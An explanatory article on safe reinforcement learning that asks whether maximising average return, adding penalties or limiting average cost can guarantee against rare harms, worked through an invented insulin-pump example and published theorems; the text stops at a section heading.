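# Whether average-return reinforcement learning can guarantee avoidance of rare harmful outcomes

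## What would count as a guarantee against rare harm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that designers assign to what happens at each moment, such as points in a game, distance covered by a walking robot, or time a patient's blood glucose spends in a healthy range. The usual aim is to make the total reward high on average. That may be enough for a game, but in medicine or driving, people also want some assurance about the rare occasions when things go badly. This assurance can take several forms, which vary widely in strength.

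### Rewards, policies and averages

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything from the past that is relevant to the future. This condition is hard to meet for an insulin pump. The state must include more than a glucose reading, because what happens next also depends on insulin delivered an hour ago that is still active.

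A policy is the rule by which the controller picks an action in each state. It may be fixed (this reading, that dose) or may give each possible action a probability. One pass through the process under a policy is a run, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, all rewards count equally. When it is lower, later rewards count for less, which, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. The choice of γ also affects safety, because discounting can leave delayed harm with little influence on the current decision. For a pump that acts every five minutes with γ = 0.99, a reward two hours away keeps 79% of its weight, and a reward a day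 away keeps less than 6%.

Because every step involves chance, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The expected return, or average return, is the mean return over all the runs the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The long-run average reward is easily confused with the expected return. It is the reward per step in a process that goes on for ever, and *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes it as its objective. It averages over time, whereas the expected return averages over possible runs. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) reasonably criticises discounted returns for favouring short-term gains in tasks without an end. But according to *An Empirical Study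 of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), when γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also optimal for the long-run average. Switching to the long-run average does little to guard against rare harm, because a single disaster with a finite penalty leaves the average over an endless run unchanged.

### Two insulin policies

This example and its numbers are invented. An insulin pump chooses a dose every five minutes. One run is one day, γ is 1, and the return is the day's score, with points for keeping glucose in a healthy range. A brisk policy corrects high glucose quickly, averages 100 points a day, and causes severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose) on 1 day in 1,000. A cautious policy tolerates somewhat higher glucose, averages 98 points, and never causes severe hypoglycaemia.

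The brisk policy's 100 points already include its bad days. A learning method that compares the two policies by expected return will therefore select the brisk one, which is the correct choice by that standard.

The medical asymmetry behind the example is real. Insulin lowers blood glucose, which the brain depends on. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) counts a reading under 70 mg/dL as hypoglycaemia and one under 54 mg/dL as needing immediate action. It classes an episode as severe if the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever the reading. Such an episode can progress to seizure, coma or death, and it can develop fast. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 15 minutes, peaks at one hour and lasts two to four hours. *The Other Face of Insulin*, a review of insulin overdose, attributes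 up to 10% of deaths among young people with type 1 diabetes to severe hypoglycaemia.

High glucose does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Preventing this damage is a serious reason to favour the brisk policy. In a large randomised trial in type 1 diabetes that the American Diabetes Association cites, intensive treatment reduced the onset and progression of these complications by 50 to 76% compared with the standard treatment of the time. A cautious policy also cannot simply withhold insulin, because a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within hours to days.

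### A ladder of guarantees

It is easier to make exact claims about harm if it is recorded separately from reward, as a cost. The cost might be 1 for a day with severe hypoglycaemia and 0 for any other day, or it might count the minutes spent below 54 mg/dL. The table lists possible guarantees from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | What must be true | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is low on average | The expected total cost stays below a limit | A few terrible runs, if the others cost little |
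| Harm is improbable | The probability of harm stays below a level δ | Harm of any severity in a fraction of runs smaller than δ |
| Harm is impossible with probability one | The probability of harm is zero | Harm, if the assumed probabilities are wrong |
| Harm is impossible under every disturbance in a stated set | No sequence of disturbances from the set leads to harm | Harm from a disturbance outside the set |

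The literature classifies levels of safety in different ways. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses three levels, in which a method encourages safety, provides it with a stated probability, or guarantees it. Penalties, which subtract from the reward when harm occurs, are on the lowest level, along with limits on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers constraints on expected cost, on the probability of entering an unsafe state, and on cost "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The requirement that safety hold under all admissible disturbances comes from control engineering, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside the probabilistic and average versions. Maximising average return does not by itself place a policy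 at any of these levels, and that paper's comparison of methods lists "none intrinsic" for ordinary reinforcement learning without a model of the system.

The brisk policy can still satisfy the weaker guarantees. If each bad day costs 1, its average cost is 0.001 a day and its daily probability of harm is also 0.001, so it meets any limit above that figure on either of the first two rungs. The two rungs differ once cost measures duration or severity. Diabetes care, for example, uses a limit on an average. For people who wear a continuous glucose monitor, the American Diabetes Association recommends less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL, which is about three hours and twenty minutes over two weeks. A patient can stay within the goal with ten minutes every day or with one unbroken episode of three hours, and the second is more frightening. The association also recommends reviewing the treatment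 plan after a single episode below 54 mg/dL, so it does not rely on the average alone.

A guarantee of safety with probability one requires different information from a guarantee against every disturbance in a stated set, although Brunke and colleagues treat a chance constraint (a limit on the probability of harm) as identical to a hard constraint when the probability of safety is set to 1. The probability-one guarantee requires a probability model of what can go wrong. If that model gives a nonzero probability to errors of any size, as the bell curve does, the guarantee is usually impossible to establish. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) calls a zero probability of failure infeasible under such unbounded models.

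The strongest guarantee relies on fixed bounds on disturbances instead of probabilities. For the pump, a designer might assume that the patient never misjudges a meal by more than 30 grams of carbohydrate, and then prove that no sequence of misjudgements within that margin ends in severe hypoglycaemia. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) gives the formal definition. A set of states is safe if some policy keeps the system inside it forever under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. Wider bounds protect against more disturbances but leave fewer safe states, so the controller has less freedom. If the assumed margin is wide enough, the pump may have no safe dose to give.

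Designers therefore do not demand the strongest guarantee everywhere. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that they require accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Designers often combine hard and soft constraints. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on a controller's commands are typically hard, while limits on the resulting state may be soft. For example, an insulin pump can always enforce a maximum dose because it controls the dose. It does not directly control glucose, and a permitted dose can still be too much for someone who has just skipped lunch.

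### A step, a run or a lifetime?

"Harm has a probability below 1 in 1,000" means little unless we know whether the limit applies to each time step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues apply their probabilistic constraint to each time step. Wachi and colleagues apply theirs to the whole run, limiting the probability that an unsafe state occurs at any step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise requires the system to remain in its safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. A pump that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each decision carried an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of harm, harm would occur on about a quarter of all days.

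The arithmetic behind that figure applies to any repeated risk. Let p be the probability of harm in one trial and N the number of trials. The chance of escaping harm once is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance of escaping it every time is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of harm at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the brisk policy, p is 0.001 per day, so the formula gives a risk of 3% over a 30-day month, about 31% over a year, and 97% over ten years. A patient who wants a yearly risk under 1% needs a daily risk of no more than about 1 in 36,000.

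This result depends partly on the assumption that episodes are independent, which does not hold for real patients. According to the American Diabetes Association, the strongest risk factor for hypoglycaemia is having had it before. Suppose, at one extreme, that one patient in 1,000 had an episode every day and the others never had any. The daily risk for a patient drawn at random would still be 1 in 1,000, and so would the yearly risk. At the other extreme, if no patient had more than one episode in a year, the yearly risk would be 36.5%. The daily risk is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the yearly risk on its own. It does determine the expected number of episodes, which for 10,000 patients on the brisk policy would be about ten a day, however the episodes cluster.

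A system can satisfy every limit now and still be unable to avoid violating one later, as Schoellig and colleagues point out. For example, a patient's glucose may read 100 mg/dL while a large dose of insulin has yet to take effect. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove any, so it may be unable to keep the patient's glucose from falling too low, even though a check of the current reading would find nothing wrong.

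### During learning or only afterwards?

The brisk policy's rate of 1 in 1,000 describes a finished policy. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trying actions and observing the results, and the doses it tries during training may be far worse than those it settles on. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during both training and deployment, but many methods do not attempt this. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods with soft constraints as letting the controller explore all actions and states regardless of safety. Their advantage is that they need no explicit model of the system, because the controller learns about danger from experience.

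That exchange is a poor one for rare harm. A controller that learns about severe hypoglycaemia only from experience has to cause some, and under the brisk policy it would wait 1,000 days on average for the first episode. A guarantee that covers the first dose has to rely on something known beforehand, such as a model of the patient, a bound on the disturbances or a policy already known to be safe. Designers can also train the controller in a simulator, where it can't harm real patients, but the guarantee then applies only to simulated patients until someone shows that it holds for real ones.

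### In the world or in a model?

Every guarantee on the ladder is conditional. Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees derive only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. In the running example, the guarantee of "never" holds for the cautious policy because the example stipulates it. For a real pump, an engineer would have to derive it from a model of how insulin, food and exercise affect glucose, and real patients deviate from such models.

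The problem often lies in the disturbance set. The 2017 *General Safety Framework* computes its safe states from an estimated set, since the true disturbances are unknown. Suppose engineers estimate the bounds from a patient's records and can say only that the bounds are right with probability 95%. Their proof may cover every disturbance within those bounds, but it does not cover the 5% chance that the bounds are wrong. They can therefore promise this patient safety only with probability at least 95%, which belongs on the second rung of the ladder.

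## Why can penalised rewards still permit rare harm?

The usual first remedy for a policy like the brisk one is to add a penalty for harm and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. A large enough penalty gives the cautious policy the higher average return, and for some systems researchers have proved that it removes harm altogether. But the penalty needed grows as the harm becomes rarer.

### A penalty is a price

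Let L be the penalty for a day with severe hypoglycaemia. The brisk policy incurs it on 1 day in 1,000, so its expected return falls from 100 to 100 − L/1,000. The cautious policy never incurs it, so its expected return stays at 98. The brisk policy therefore has the higher expected return whenever L is below 2,000. A penalty of 500 is five times the pump's average daily return, but it lowers the brisk policy's expected return only to 99.5, which is still above 98.

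Now suppose the brisk policy causes harm on only 1 day in 1,000,000. Its return is 100 − L/1,000,000, and the threshold for L rises to 2,000,000. A harmful episode is no worse for the patient, but the penalty has to be a thousand times larger because the brisk policy now collects its two extra points on a million days, or about 2,700 years, for each day on which it incurs the penalty.

The same reasoning works for any two policies. Let A be the riskier one, with expected return R_A and harm probability p_A, and let B have R_B and p_B. With the penalty, each policy scores R − Lp, so B comes out ahead when

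L > (R_A − R_B) / (p_A − p_B).

The threshold is the difference in return divided by the difference in harm probability, so it is small when harm is common. If the brisk policy caused a mild low on one day in five and the cautious policy caused none, a penalty of just over 10 would be enough.

L therefore sets how many points outweigh one severe episode. An engineer who sets it to 1,500 accepts one severe episode for any gain above 1,500 points. If that figure accurately reflects how bad an episode is compared with years of slightly high glucose, then the penalty is set correctly and the brisk policy is the better treatment. But the engineer has then judged which risks are worth taking, and has not limited the risk.

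### When every policy carries some risk

Suppose the cautious policy, which so far has had no risk, also causes severe hypoglycaemia on 1 day in 100,000, because the patient sometimes skips a meal after a dose. A penalty slightly above 2,000 still ranks it above the brisk policy. But no penalty, however large, reduces the cautious policy's own risk, because a penalty only changes how the learning method ranks the available policies. As the penalty L grows, that ranking approaches a ranking by harm probability alone. The top policy is then the one least likely to cause harm, and if its probability of harm is 1 in 100,000 per day, the patient still faces that risk.

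Very large penalties can also do damage. Suppose one policy averages 97 points before penalties, with 10 episodes per million days, and another averages 60 points with 9. If the penalty per episode exceeds 37 million points (37 divided by one millionth), the learning method selects the second policy, which gives up more than a third of the patient's glucose control to prevent one episode every 2,700 years.

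*The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a worst-case cost limit, states that if some policy meets the limit and has a finite expected return, then as the penalty grows to infinity, the optimal policy avoids violations with probability one. If no policy meets the limit, every policy incurs the penalty and no method can satisfy the constraint. The paper proposes to ensure that some policy meets the limit by setting it at a high quantile of the costs recorded in an existing policy's correct answers. The runs that stayed under the limit are evidence that such a policy exists, but they do not prove that any policy stays under it on every run.

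### The exact-penalty theorem

The best defence of penalties comes from *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), which proves that, for a broad class of systems, every optimal controller is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

Their systems are deterministic, so the present state and action fix the next state exactly. The controller must never enter certain states, called failure states. For the pump, these might be all states with glucose below 54 mg/dL. The controller has to look more than one step ahead, because a patient may already be certain to enter a failure state when a large dose has yet to take effect.

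Massiani and colleagues handle this with the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which at least one controller can avoid failure forever. The patient with too much active insulin is outside the kernel, so failure will follow whatever the controller does. The theorem also assumes that there is a fixed number of steps, T, within which failure occurs from any state outside the kernel under every controller.

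Given these assumptions, if the penalty is above the threshold and a run starts inside the kernel, every optimal controller stays inside forever and earns as much as the best safe controller could. A huge penalty does not make an optimal controller needlessly cautious, because the controller never incurs the penalty and its return therefore does not depend on the penalty's size. In theory, an engineer who does not know the threshold can overshoot it by any margin without lowering the return.

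The proof compares a step that leaves the kernel with one that stays inside. Outside the kernel, a controller can collect rewards for at most T steps before it fails, and discounting multiplies the penalty by at least γ^T. Its return is therefore at most a fixed sum minus Lγ^T, which falls without limit as L grows. Inside the kernel, a safe controller is always available and never incurs the penalty, so the best return is at least some value that does not depend on L. Once L is large enough, every step out of the kernel is worse than every step that stays inside, so no optimal controller leaves.

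In discrete time, the argument gives this threshold:

L* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

R_out is the highest reward for a single step outside the kernel, so the first term is the most reward a controller can collect there before it inevitably fails. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the kernel or is taken outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system inside. Their difference is an upper bound on the immediate gain from leaving. V_min is the return of the best safe controller from the worst state in the kernel. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives.

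Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, V_min is 0, and γ is 0.99. Then R_out and R_leave are at most 1, and R_stay is at least 0. If failure comes within 10 steps, the first term is 10.47 and the second is 1.01. Dividing their sum by 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904 gives a penalty threshold of about 12.7. If failure can take 500 steps, the sum is about 100 and 0.99^500 is about 0.0066, so the threshold is about 15,300. These values are sufficient, but a smaller penalty may work in a particular system.

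The threshold also depends on the rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 point for resting at the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave 1 point for being near the right distance at any speed, the satellite could earn points on its way to a crash, and the controller was safe everywhere only with a penalty of at least 111. With a third reward, which subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136. Subtracting points in this way makes safe states less attractive, so the controller can lose fewer points by ending the run.

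The theorem is consistent with the arithmetic of the brisk policy because it covers deterministic systems, in which a controller that leaves the kernel is certain to fail. Only discounting then reduces the weight of the penalty, so the threshold involves no division by a small probability. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to systems with disturbances if the controller can still avoid failure from some states whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend limits on risk instead. They also show that the equivalence fails if the designer accepts a small positive risk, a case that belongs with limits on average harm.

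Requiring failure to occur within a bounded time is also restrictive. In smooth physical models, a system that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, like a pencil balanced almost perfectly on its point. Massiani and colleagues answer that such models are unrealistic near the kernel's edge, because robots and people who are going to fall do so within a few steps.

### Discounting and distant harm

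The factor γ^T in the formula makes the necessary penalty grow exponentially with the delay before failure. For an idealised deterministic pump whose bad doses always cause harm within four hours, or 48 steps, the same rewards as before give a penalty threshold of about 65 when γ = 0.99 and about 1,740 when γ = 0.9. The harm is the same in both cases, but the lower γ gives so little weight to events four hours away that the penalty must be much larger to have an effect.

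One remedy is to impose the penalty earlier. Massiani and colleagues advise that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. For an insulin pump, that would mean penalising the dose that makes low blood sugar unavoidable, rather than the low blood sugar itself. To do this, an engineer needs to know where the viability kernel ends, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

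Raising γ also helps, up to a point. One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf that loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains a point per unit of time while falling off the near edge. The time constant τ measures the robot's foresight, and a larger τ gives distant rewards more weight. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a fall lasting 1 unit of time, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 59 at τ = 0.2 and 4.4 at τ = 1. The threshold rises to 5.4 at τ = 10, because a farsighted robot also gives weight to the points it would lose all the way to the far end.

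Delay and rarity both raise the penalty needed to deter a harm, and their effects multiply. Suppose the brisk policy gains its two extra points immediately, while the harm comes twelve hours later with probability 1 in 1,000. At γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, a penalty keeps 23.5% of its weight after 144 steps, so the size needed to offset the gain rises from 2,000 to about 8,500.

### Adding chance to the theorem

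Real patients respond partly at random. A random system still has a finite threshold if it has finitely many states and actions and at least one policy with zero probability of harm.

The comparison of two policies extends to a finite MDP with discounting, where at least one optimal policy assigns a single fixed action to each state and there are only finitely many policies of that kind. Some of these have zero probability of harm. Let q be the smallest harm probability among the others, and let Δ be the most by which any policy's return exceeds that of the best zero-risk policy. For a policy with harm probability p, the earlier threshold is its advantage divided by p, which can't be more than Δ/q. If the penalty L is applied once and at full weight, any L above Δ/q therefore gives every risky policy a lower return than the best zero-risk policy. This bound is finite but grows in proportion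 to 1/q. In the insulin example, Δ is 2 and q is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, which gives the earlier thresholds of 2,000 and 2,000,000.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a sufficient penalty in terms of the system's own parts. For rewards between 0 and r_max, it is

L = r_max / (p γ^n (1 − γ)).

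Here n is the number of states and p is the smallest probability of any possible path of n steps. If b is the smallest non-zero probability of any single transition, p is at least b^n. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An unsafe policy has some route to harm that never visits the same state twice, so the route takes fewer than n steps.
2. The system follows that route with probability at least b^n, and discounting leaves at least γ^n of the penalty.
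3. The policy can't earn more than r_max/(1 − γ) in total, so with a penalty of this size its expected return is negative.
4. A zero-risk policy never scores below zero, so it beats every unsafe one.

The bound can be very large. For a system with 10 states, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the deterministic version of the formula gives about 110. If transitions can have probabilities as low as 0.1, the random version gives about 1.1 trillion. The true threshold may be far lower, since the formula allows for the least likely possible route, but an engineer would have to know the transition probabilities to find out.

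*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) covers systems in which zero risk may be out of reach, and defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of harm. Each run continues until it reaches an end state, and some end states are unsafe. The paper's sufficient penalty is the range of possible rewards, multiplied by the longest expected duration of a run and divided by the system's "controllability". Controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, measured from the state where that difference is largest. This is the same ratio as before, with an upper bound on the difference in return divided by a lower bound on the difference in risk. When actions have little influence on the risk, controllability is close to zero and the penalty has to be very large.

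The experiments also show that even the least harm achievable can be considerable. In a small grid world, a learner had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, but a random action sometimes replaced the one it chose. As random actions became more frequent, both the learned penalty and the failure rate rose. Because the learner started next to the lava, no policy could avoid every accident.

The restriction to finitely many policies matters because insulin doses vary continuously. Suppose that a setting d between 0 and 1 controls how aggressively the pump corrects high glucose. It adds 2d points to the cautious policy's 98 and causes harm with probability d²/1,000. With a penalty of L, the penalised return is 98 + 2d − Ld²/1,000. For L above 1,000, this is highest at d = 1,000/L, which is never zero. A penalty of 10,000 leaves a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, and a penalty of 100,000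 leaves 1 in 10 million. Raising the penalty reduces the risk quickly, but no finite penalty removes it, even though the pump is perfectly safe at d = 0, because a small enough increase in d from zero always adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts.

### The threshold is unknown in advance

All these formulas need transition probabilities, times to failure or the edge of the viability kernel. Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they do not have this information, so the next question is whether a better-designed reward could work without it.

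*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that discounted rewards cannot always enforce a safety goal, even when they are based on a finite memory of the run so far. For some systems, whatever the reward rule, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that is optimal for the reward is not optimal for the safety goal. The two insulin policies roughly illustrate why. Once an engineer has fixed L, there could always be a patient whom the brisk policy harms on fewer than 2 days in every L, and for that patient the brisk policy scores higher.

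*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) describes the same limitation in methods that translate a formal goal into a reward on an enlarged set of states. The translation is faithful only past a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities, so nobody can certify a fixed choice beforehand. The paper's own algorithm uses neither the discount nor the translation. It learns the probability of reaching a target directly, starting from a value of 1 at the target and 0 at every other end state. If every run must eventually end, the algorithm converges to the best policy with probability one, without knowing or estimating the transition probabilities. For a pump, the target might be the end of a day without a severe episode. The guarantee applies only as learning continues indefinitely, and the objective includes no other aspect of glucose control.

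Long-run average rewards are another way to address this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that translations into this kind of reward can preserve optimality whatever the transition probabilities are. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a reward of 1 in safe states and 0 elsewhere, and links the best long-run average to the probability of staying safe. If failure is permanent, a run that never fails averages 1 and a run that fails averages 0 in the long run, however late the failure comes, so the expected average is the probability of never failing. By contrast, subtracting a finite penalty once in an endless run leaves the average unchanged. But the 0-or-1 reward covers only safety, so an engineer who adds points for good glucose control has to decide again how many points an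 episode is worth.

A more practical approach is to let the learner set the penalty. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) set the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest state values the learner has estimated so far. In their 2023 paper, they tested a closely related rule on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. That robot collided far less often than robots trained with explicit cost limits, but it also earned less reward.

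Such a gap estimates how much return is at stake, which is the numerator of the threshold, but does not divide it by the small difference in risk. The 2023 paper sets controllability to 1, its value in a deterministic task, and relies on further accidents to raise the penalty when the task is random. In the insulin example, daily values between 0 and 100 would give a first penalty of about 100, a twentieth of what is needed. Under the brisk policy, an accident that might correct the penalty happens once every 1,000 days on average, and a learner that never experiences one gets no correction.

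### Learning with a very large penalty

Setting the penalty far above the threshold, say to a billion, has no downside in theory but makes learning harder in practice. In the grid world of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies, and large ones lengthened training. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and to an ill-conditioned problem, in which small numerical errors grow into large ones. They suggest choosing the smallest sufficient penalty, which again raises the problem of not knowing the threshold.

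Some of the difficulty is statistical. At the threshold of 2,000, the brisk policy incurs a 2,000-point penalty on an average of one day in 1,000. The standard deviation of the daily penalty is about 63 points, but the difference between the two policies is only 2 points. Reducing the standard error of the average to 2 points takes about 1,000 days of data. If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000,000 and the penalty is 2,000,000, the standard deviation is 2,000 and the same precision takes about a million days. A larger penalty gives the rare event more weight but does not make it more frequent, so in general the number of days needed is about 1/p, where p is the daily probability of harm.

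The theorem also concerns exactly optimal policies, which learning rarely produces. Suppose that L is 4,000, twice the threshold, so that the brisk policy scores 96 and the cautious policy 98. A learner that chooses between the two with equal probability each morning averages 97, only 1 point below the best score, but it still causes severe hypoglycaemia on 1 day in 2,000.

With L at 1,000,000, a policy within 1 point of the best can cause harm on only about 1 day in a million. Larger penalties therefore help as long as the learner stays accurate to within a point, but that is hard when scores range over a million points. An error of 0.1% of the penalty is 1,000 points. The brisk policy now scores −900, only 998 points below the cautious policy, so a learner with that margin of error could still choose it.

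The proof relies on being able to lower the values of states outside the viability kernel without changing the values of those inside. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so a huge negative value outside the kernel can distort its estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty ensures safety for neural network controllers.

### Policies that stay partly random

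Many widely used algorithms keep the policy random by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. A setting called the temperature, written α, controls the size of the bonus. The bonus is thought to improve exploration, but with it the penalty theorem's guarantee is no longer exact.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that with entropy regularisation, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe, even in a deterministic system. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the value of the action, including later rewards, penalties and entropy bonuses. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every action has a nonzero probability, including actions that take the system out of the viability kernel.

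The 2025 paper nevertheless proves that, for any tolerance δ, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each kernel-leaving action at or below δ. Raising the penalty further also brings the policy as close as desired to the best policy that strictly obeys the constraint. The mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action, is exactly safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. An engineer can therefore remove the randomness before deployment, though the policy still takes random actions during training.

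How small δ has to be depends on how often the danger comes up. Suppose a pump has a safe action and a dangerous one at every step, and their values differ by 10. At temperature α = 1, it takes the dangerous action about once in 22,000 steps. With 288 steps a day, that is 1.3% of days. Doubling the temperature raises the rate to about 1 step in 150, and the pump then takes the dangerous action on 86% of days. Restoring the original rate would require doubling the gap in value too. Massiani and colleagues saw the same effect in a grid world with a cliff, where any fixed penalty stopped being enough once the temperature was high enough.

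Randomness in training also made the controllers safer. The 2025 experiments trained controllers to keep a simulated pendulum from tipping past 90 degrees, with rewards that encouraged it to lean towards 40 degrees. The tests used the mode of each trained policy and added random disturbances to its actions. With disturbances of up to half the maximum torque, controllers trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, and those trained at 0.5 avoided it in all of them. The entropy bonus had favoured states with many safe actions left, so the pendulum stayed further from the 90-degree limit.

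The results were less clear for a simulated hopping robot, again trained with the penalty and tested using the mode of each policy. Even without added disturbances, the average success rate over 25 training runs ranged from 89% to 100% across the ten temperatures, and it did not rise steadily with temperature. Massiani and colleagues attribute the wide variation between runs to suboptimal solutions found during learning. At high temperatures, some robots avoided falling by standing still.

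## Can a limit on average harm do what a reward cannot?

An engineer who adds a penalty for harm to the reward has to work out how large it must be to keep the risk acceptable. It seems simpler to set a limit on average harm and ask for the policy with the highest average return within that limit. Researchers have proved that, in general, no reward can express this request. How much protection the limit gives depends on what the engineer chooses to average.

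### What a single reward can express

Suppose an engineer allows severe hypoglycaemia on at most 1 day in 2,000. The brisk policy averages 100 points but causes harm on 1 day in 1,000, which breaks the limit. The cautious policy averages 98 points and causes no harm, so it meets the limit. A third option is to toss a coin each morning and use the brisk policy on heads and the cautious policy on tails. This averages 99 points and causes harm on 1 day in 2,000, which just meets the limit. The engineer therefore ranks the coin toss first, the cautious policy second and the brisk policy last.

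No reward produces this ranking. The coin-toss policy follows each of the other two policies on half of all days, so under any reward its expected return is exactly halfway between theirs and can't be higher than both.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the general result. They study tasks with several rewards, in which some rule turns the separate average returns into one ranking of all policies. They ask when a single Markovian reward, whose points depend only on the current state and action, gives the same ranking. Their answer is that it can do so only if the rule amounts to a linear weighting:

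R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k

If R₁ measures benefit and R₂ measures harm, a linear weighting of the two is benefit minus a penalty. "Maximise benefit subject to a harm limit" is not a linear weighting, so no Markovian reward can express it except in trivial cases. In these cases, every policy meets the limit, no policy does, or benefit and safety rank the policies identically. The proof also shows that no Markovian reward can express strict priority of one reward over another, again with trivial exceptions.

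Skalse and Abate's other theorem concerns risk aversion. Many people would prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this preference with a concave function, which rises more and more slowly, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. An engineer might hope to find a new reward whose return is, say, the logarithm of the old return. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards put all runs in the same order, their returns G₁ and G₂ must satisfy

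G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b greater than 0.

This is an affine transformation, which changes only the unit and zero point of the scale. It does not change attitudes to risk, so no new reward can reproduce the exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic functions that economists commonly use. The condition on the discount factor excludes few cases, since engineers typically set the factor to 0.9 or more.

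The obstacle is that a Markovian reward must give the same points for the same action in the same state, whatever the day's score so far. Under a logarithm, 5 extra points matter far more when that score is 5 than when it is 95.

Both theorems have limited scope. The linear-weighting result requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, which is much more than making the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives a point each time the controller does what the policy prescribes. Such a reward doesn't help an engineer who has yet to find the policy. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex task, so the reward also has to compare the imperfect policies that learning might produce. The exact-penalty theorem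 for deterministic systems concerns only optimal controllers, so it does not conflict with the linear-weighting result.

A reward can also do more in a fixed, known environment. The theorem on risk aversion involves comparing all sequences of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. If an environment has only one route to each state, as in a tree, the state identifies the whole history, so the reward can depend on that history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives efficient algorithms that take a finite environment and a task, and either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. For example, no suitable reward exists in an environment with two states and two actions if the task accepts only the policies that choose a different action in each state.

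Knowing the environment matters especially for instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that some reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but that no single reward can express a nontrivial one in every environment. An insulin pump's instruction might be never to give a dose that makes severely low blood sugar unavoidable. An engineer who knew one patient's physiology exactly could list the states to penalise, but another patient would need a different list.

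### Absolute priority and the continuity axiom

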